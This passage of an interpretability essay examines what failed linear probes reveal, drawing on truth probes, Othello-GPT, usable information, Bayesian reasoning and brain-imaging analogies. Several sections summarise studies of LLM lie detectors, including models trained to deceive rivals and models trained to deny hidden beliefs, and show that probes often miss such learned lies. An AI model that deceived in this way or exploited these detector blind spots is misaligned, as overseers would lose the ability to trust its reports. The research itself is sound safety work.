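*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more widely in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on statements from any one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

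A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues rightly conclude that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove they share no direction. But the shared direction can't represent only whether a statement is true. The labels in the "dishonest" dataset are reversed, so a probe that detected only truth would rank every pair backwards. The joint probe must be detecting something closer to whether the statement is honest in its context, or combining several features that together fit the labels.

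The researchers found several general truth directions by removing the joint probe's direction from the activations, training another probe, and repeating the process. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each worked across all the datasets. After removing the general directions, the researchers still found others that worked for one kind of truth but fell towards chance on the rest.

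Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly less confident. This conflicts with Marks and Tegmark's results, in which edits worked best with a direction trained on both polarities. Whether models use a general truth direction when they answer remains unsettled.

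### Polarity was one hidden variable among many

Modelling polarity explained and fixed the failure on statements containing "not". But a probe still can't distinguish truth from another variable that agrees with truth throughout its training data.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reproduced the problem with a different variable. In its game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it gave the wrong bit to every rival in the test. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still linearly readable.

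The role of ally or rival takes the place of polarity here. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the training data can't determine which one the probe learns. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

The probe trained on both roles had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than anything the model has computed.

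von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for further variables of this kind. Bürger is one of the authors. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as a flat-earther and collected its false answers, along with the correct answers it gave as an ordinary assistant. They then tested whether probes scored the correct answers higher. In a second test, they placed both answers after the prompt for the character, so that the prompt could not give the label away. In a third, only the wrong answer followed an instruction. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

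| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat format, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe's training data included both polarities, so it should have had no trouble with "not". It still ranked almost every pair backwards in the last test, apparently because it favoured answers that follow instructions. The probe in the bottom row also learned from questions to which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. This separated truth from obedience, in the same way that adding negated statements separates $t_G$ from $t_P$. (Its training data also covered one more topic, chemical symbols.)

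We have no reason to think the list of such variables is now complete. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a probe on the model's reply to that follow-up question. Von Klinski and colleagues found that this kind of probe scored almost perfectly on the instruction test and two similar tests on Gemma 4 31B, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. They could not identify the cause.

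### Truth, belief and intention

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. They give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex, but it isn't lying in either case. Even a perfect probe for true statements would not show whether the model is lying, because it would show only that the sentence is false.

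Role-play also raises the question of whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues decided that a model playing a flat-earther is lying if its claims contradict what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This is reasonable for a safety test, but someone who counted only the character's beliefs would label the same replies honest.

To get clearer cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. One reasons that the user is female, uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and then says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers tested two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities. On the original models, prompted to lie, the three detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained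 models, the range was 0.50 to 0.65. None of the detectors was a plain truth probe, so the result is only weak evidence about $t_G$, but it shows that success on prompted lies does not always carry over to lies a model has learned in training.

A model may also fail to use a truth that a probe can read. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, probed six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In all six, probes could read almost perfectly whether negated statements were true, but several models' answers did not reflect this until after that training. If believing something requires acting on it, the probes' success didn't show that those models believed what the probes read.

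Intention is even further from what a truth probe measures. Researchers can train separate probes for intention, for example by pairing the same fact with a prompt to be honest and a prompt to deceive. But Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of prompts explained about 71% of the variation in these probes' performance.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested truth probes on statements that mislead without being false. For instance, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats could reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. In three models, probes trained on plain statements flagged 79% to 84% of lies but only 47% to 57% of these misleading replies. Training the probes on short dialogues raised the rate for misleading replies to between 64%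 and 83%. This makes the probes better at detecting deception, but each of those flags is an error for a truth probe because the misleading replies are true.

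## What does a failed linear probe allow one to conclude?

Researchers have used failed linear probes to support three different claims about a network:

- Its activations do not contain the information.
- They contain the information, but in no linear form.
- They do not linearly encode the particular variable that the researcher chose as the target.

A failed linear probe is evidence only about the variable it was trained to predict. With enough data and a competent training run, a low score shows that this variable has no linear form in the activations tested, on the inputs tested. Concluding that the information itself has no linear form would require ruling out every variable that could carry the same state, and usually nobody has tried more than one or two. For example, a failed probe for whether discs are black or white doesn't rule out a linear representation of whether they are "mine"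 or "yours", or of any other labels from which one could work out the position.

In symbols, let $L(T)$ mean that a linear probe can predict the target $T$ accurately, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of targets that describe the state. If $T_0$ is the target in the experiment, then

$$\text{shown: not } L(T_0) \qquad\qquad \text{claimed: not } L(T)\ \text{for every } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

The claim implies the result, but the result doesn't imply the claim.

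The set $\mathcal{T}$ must be limited to the fair relabellings described earlier. If it included targets built from random weights, everything would have a linear form in every network, and the claim would be meaningless.

"Linear" can also mean different things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) separates several claims that researchers often treat as one, including that changing a feature always shifts the activation by the same vector, and that a weighted sum of the activation recovers the feature. A failed probe is evidence only against the second claim. The shift could be constant but too small, compared with everything else that varies, for any weighted sum to recover the feature.

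### Information and usable information

Suppose a disc is equally likely to be black or white, and a reader has to state a probability for each colour. The reader's penalty is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability they gave to the correct colour. The penalty is 1 bit for $q = 0.5$, about 0.15 bits for $q = 0.9$, and 0 for $q = 1$. The lowest average penalty a reader can achieve without any evidence is 1 bit.

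Now let the reader see the activation $h$. The mutual information between the target $T$ and the activation is the amount by which the best possible reader can lower the average penalty:

$$I(T;h) = H(T) - H(T \mid h)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the lowest average penalty without the activation, and $H(T \mid h)$ is the lowest with it.

A one-to-one relabelling makes no difference to the best possible reader, which has unlimited computing power and can translate each prediction of the old labels into the new ones. In Othello, knowing whose turn it is lets you convert the colour of every disc into its owner, and back again. The activations therefore have exactly the same mutual information with the colours and turn as with the owners and turn.

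Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, allow only readers from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h)$$

Each term is now the lowest average penalty that a reader in the family can achieve. If the family contains every possible reader, the formula gives mutual information again. For linear regression, it gives $R^2$ times the variance of the target.

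Relabelling can change this quantity because a reader in the family may be unable to convert its predictions from one set of labels to the other. Converting ownership to colour requires multiplying ownership by turn parity, which a linear reader can't do. The table shows how many bits different readers can extract about one disc from the simplified activation used earlier, which stores ownership and turn parity linearly and without noise.

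| Reader | Owner | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Any function | 1 | 1 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 1 | 0 |

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) correctly notes that a variable encoded in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information but low usable information. However, low usable information does not imply a highly nonlinear encoding. Here, a linear probe recovers nothing about colour, even though the activation linearly encodes both of the variables that determine it.

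Xu and colleagues also point out that computation can create usable information, although it cannot add mutual information. A later layer that multiplied ownership by turn parity would raise the zero in the table to 1 without adding any information about the game. So a linear probe that fails after layer 4 may still succeed after layer 5.

"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" proves a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. For linear probes, four times as many examples halve the bound. Enough games can therefore show that a set of activations has almost no linearly usable information about colour, but no number of games labelled by colour will reveal anything about ownership.

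The narrow result can still be wrong because of how the probe was trained. Yao and colleagues point out that the usual penalty on large weights makes the fitted probe depend on how the activations are scaled, so a heavy penalty could make the probe miss a variable that the network stores along a direction with little variation.

A probe can also score low because the input limits how well the variable can be predicted. In Garg's experiment on combining studies, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but the best possible score from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47.

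### How much a failure should change one's mind

Let $E$ be the hypothesis that the network holds the state in some linear form, and let $F$ be the failure of a linear probe. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $E$ after the failure:

$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(F \mid E)\,P(E) + P(F \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

Suppose that a researcher starts at 0.5. If no linear form exists, the probe fails with probability 0.98, and the remaining 2% allows for leaks and lucky results. If a linear form does exist, the tested target would still miss it 40% of the time. The researcher should then end at

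$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.5}{0.40 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show what matters:

| Starting probability of a linear form | Chance that the probe misses it | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

If a probe has a 40% chance of missing a linear form that exists, someone who was fairly confident of a linear form should still think it more likely than not after the probe fails. This may be roughly why Olah and Wattenberg could look at the same Othello results and expect opposite things. If the chance of a miss is 5%, both someone who started out fairly confident and someone who started out less confident should conclude that a linear form is unlikely. The strength of a negative result as evidence therefore depends on how good the case is that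 the researcher tried the right target. More data and better training reduce the misses caused by a badly fitted probe, but not those caused by the wrong labels.

Repeating the experiment may not help either. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed after all eight layers, but the eight failures are little more evidence than one would be. All eight probes used the same labels, so if the labels were wrong for one layer, they were probably wrong for all of them. If the tests had been independent, each with a 40% chance of missing a linear form that exists, the eight failures would have lowered the probability of a linear form from 50% to below 0.1%.

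The same problem affects an argument in *Representation in large language models* (2025). This philosophical paper argues that if every attempted probe fails, we have strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the probes differ. If twenty probes fail, the evidence is far stronger when they had different targets than when they all had the same one.

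A nonlinear probe's success has a less obvious effect. Divide the 0.5 for "no linear form" equally between two possibilities: the network lacks the information, or it holds the information only nonlinearly. Suppose also that a nonlinear probe succeeds whenever the information is present. Its success then eliminates the possibility of missing information, and the probability of a linear form becomes

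$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.5}{0.40 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.25} \approx 0.45$$

On these numbers, a linear probe's failure together with a nonlinear probe's success should make a hidden linear form more likely (0.45) than the linear failure alone would (0.29). Li and colleagues read this pair of results as a sign of nonlinear encoding.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own behaviour, is stricter. It holds that a negative result supports only "not established", because the tested pathway is never the only possible one. This is a sensible rule for a verdict, but it ignores the difference between 0.29 and 0.05. A careful negative result should lower our confidence even when it isn't conclusive.

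### Null results in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have faced this problem for longer. Functional MRI measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue, and researchers train classifiers, often linear ones, to tell from that activity what a person is seeing or planning. *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use* gives three possible explanations for a classifier performing at chance. The brain region may not take part in the task, its patterns may differ between conditions in a way the classifier can't detect, or it may respond the same way to both conditions. The researchers had chosen regions that were active during the task, which made the first explanation unlikely, but they acknowledge that the second is hard to rule out. A region that responds the same way to both conditions may still track some other difference, as Othello-GPT does.

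*Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* warns that decoding from brain scans may also fail when the information is present, because a region's organisation is too mixed for voxels to pick up. This explanation doesn't apply to artificial networks, where researchers record every number in the activation. A failed probe on a network is therefore better evidence about the tested variable than a failed classifier on a brain scan.

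Even a large difference in scores can mislead. *Decoding the Brain* reports that Seymour and colleagues' classifiers reached 86% accuracy on activity from V1, an early visual area, but only 65% on V5/MT, which specialises in motion. It also notes that motion is generally easier to decode from V1. Someone who ranked the areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly pick V1 as the motion specialist.

Neuroimaging researchers used to average activity over many voxels to reduce noise. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* explains that these averages can hide information contained in the pattern across voxels. Linear classifiers recovered some of it. That reversal came from changing how researchers read the activity, while the one in Othello came from probing for a different variable.

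Some neuroscientists now check whether a null result supports absence. *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes* tested whether brain activity shows that an object fits its surroundings. When participants couldn't consciously see the picture, classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers then computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and treated values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. Their results fell in that range. The failed probe with a 40% chance of a miss would also fall in that range, since its Bayes factor is 0.98 / 0.40, or 2.45. With a 5% chance of a miss, the factor is 19.6, which is above the range.

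### Checks that make a negative result stronger

Each of the following checks removes a particular explanation for a failed linear probe. Three of them would have caught the Othello error.

| Check | What it can reveal | Would it have caught the Othello error? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe on the same activations | Whether the information is there | No, but it showed that the linear failure needed explaining |
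| Separate probes for odd and even moves | An encoding that changes with a second variable | Yes |
| Training on odd moves and testing on even ones | An encoding that reverses its sign | Yes |
| Planted variable | A probe too weak to find a linear encoding | No |
| Targets from the task's symmetries | A better description of the state | Yes |

If a linear probe fails but a nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present, provided that the nonlinear probe does much worse on an untrained network. If both probes fail, the information may still be present. For example, both kinds of probe failed to recover exact numbers from language models that did contain them.

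Fitting separate probes within subgroups works because it holds the second variable constant. The researcher only has to guess a variable that might matter, not the right target, and several are usually easy to compute, such as whose turn it is, whether a sentence contains "not", or how many digits a number has. However, probes can easily overfit small subgroups. In 512 dimensions, a linear probe with a constant term can fit any two-way labelling of up to 513 typical points, so it has to be judged by its accuracy on new examples.

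A probe's success within a subgroup doesn't show which of the two variables the network stores. A transfer test addresses this by training a probe on one subgroup and using it to classify the other. High accuracy means that both subgroups share the encoding. Accuracy near 50% could mean unrelated encodings or none. Accuracy far below 50% means that the information is present with its sign reversed, because a probe without information can't be reliably wrong. On 1,000 independent yes-or-no examples with balanced labels, guessing would score below 45% less than once in a thousand tests. The early truth probes' scores on negated statements were a sign of such a reversal.

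A researcher can test a probe by planting a variable for it to find. They add a small vector to each activation, pointing one way for black and the opposite way for white, and shorten it until the probe no longer finds it. If a probe that failed on the original activations can find very short planted vectors, the network can't be storing colour in the same simple way at any greater strength. This supports the narrow claim well, but it would not have helped with Othello, because a probe that finds planted colours still can't find ownership. Li and colleagues' linear probes in effect passed a similar check by recognising empty squares.

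The remaining check, which needs no access to the network, is to list changes to the input that leave the correct output the same and look for variables that also stay the same. In Othello, swapping all the colours and the turn is one such change, and it leaves ownership the same. Likewise, adding ten to a number leaves its last digit unchanged, which suggests digits as targets for sums. But symmetry only suggests a target, since a linear probe can read absolute colours from some chess networks even though relative colours also suit the game.

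*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a failed probe and the attempts to understand the failure. The probe was meant to test whether a language model represents the path it doesn't choose. Each problem offered two actions, A and B, which led along separate branches to different rewards. The probe had to identify a state on the rejected branch from the activation just before the answer.

Sion first checked that the model could do the task, since a model that guesses is unlikely to represent either branch. The first model, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly in only 9 of 16 simple problems, so Sion dropped it. Gemma-4-31B got all 60 simple problems and 48 of 60 harder ones right.

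On Gemma, the probe got both problems right in 2.0% of 293 pairs of related problems. Guessing would give 2.8%, and a classifier that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. But the probe represented each possible answer by a fixed vector for its name, and later tests showed that with those vectors it couldn't reliably recover even some names printed in the prompt. Its low score is therefore very little evidence about what Gemma represents.

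A redesigned version passed its positive controls, which tested for information it should have been able to find, but its score of 52.1% was not significantly above the 50% expected by chance. This second failure deserves more weight than the first because Sion had removed one known reason for a miss. Sion still concludes only that these probes did not detect the representation, not that it is absent.

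### Can any failure refute the linear hypothesis?

If every failed probe may have targeted the wrong variable, a defender of the linear representation hypothesis can explain away any failure. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued more generally that an experiment can test a hypothesis only together with the other assumptions behind the prediction.

Changing one of those assumptions can be good science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. The proposal passed an independent test in 1846, when they found Neptune. Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it.

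Nanda sees Othello as a success like the prediction of Neptune, because the linear representation he had expected was there. He writes that the result had been in doubt, and that a truly nonlinear representation of the board would have overturned many of his beliefs about networks. In their later paper, Nanda and colleagues say the linear representation hypothesis "has real predictive power".

The prediction was weaker than this makes it sound, because it specified only that some linear form existed, not which one or how long to look for it. If Nanda had found nothing after 20 hours, he could have kept searching. The case is convincing because the new labels explained so much afterwards. They followed from the rules of the game, worked on networks that Nanda had not examined, and supplied vectors that changed the predicted moves as expected. Any of these could have failed. A new label for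 every square or every layer would have had no such support.

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepted in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that some features are linear, but argued that examples of linear features, however many, don't show that all features are. His main objection is that a system can behave as if it knew something without storing it anywhere. A chess program may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, even if no internal variable represents that reason. A probe for the reason would then fail under every labelling, because there would be no such variable to find.

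In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith adds that one can rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, and calls this "a common move". One reader doubts that current methods can distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. In a later review of the post, Smith says he should have been more confident and titled the post "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

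Lee and colleagues propose a narrower hypothesis that covers one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. Under it, researchers could no longer rescue a claim of linearity by switching to another variable after a probe fails. The hypothesis is false for colour in Othello-GPT and true for ownership, and neither result affects the other. Lee and colleagues also require researchers to say whether a claim is about how a network forms a representation or how it uses one. These restrictions make each claim testable, but they leave out the question that started the dispute, which is whether Othello-GPT represents the board linearly at all.

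Changing the target variable does not always make a linear method work. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a list of symbols, then tried to change the stored symbols by editing linear subspaces. In networks with 256 hidden units, treating each symbol as a separate variable worked only 18% of the time, but treating neighbouring pairs as the variables worked 97% of the time. In networks with 64 units, neither choice worked more than 1% of the time. The same method worked on an equally small control network that didn't receive its own outputs as input, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure. They then found that the 64-unit networks store each symbol at a scale that depends on its position, and edits based on this idea worked 87% of the time.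 The negative result is convincing mainly because they also found how the networks store the symbols.

Few studies will find a complete alternative like that. A more practical way to make the broad claim refutable is to publish the list of permitted targets before testing. For example, a researcher could name five easily computed yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whose turn it is, and allow any combination of them to reverse the labels. That gives $2^5 = 32$ targets, including the original. If linear probes fail on all 32 and pass the checks above, those activations have no linear form of the state that matches any target on the list.

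Trying more targets also makes false successes more likely. If each of 32 independent tests had a 2% chance of succeeding by accident, at least one would do so about 48% of the time. The researcher should therefore retest any successful target on new data before claiming a linear encoding.
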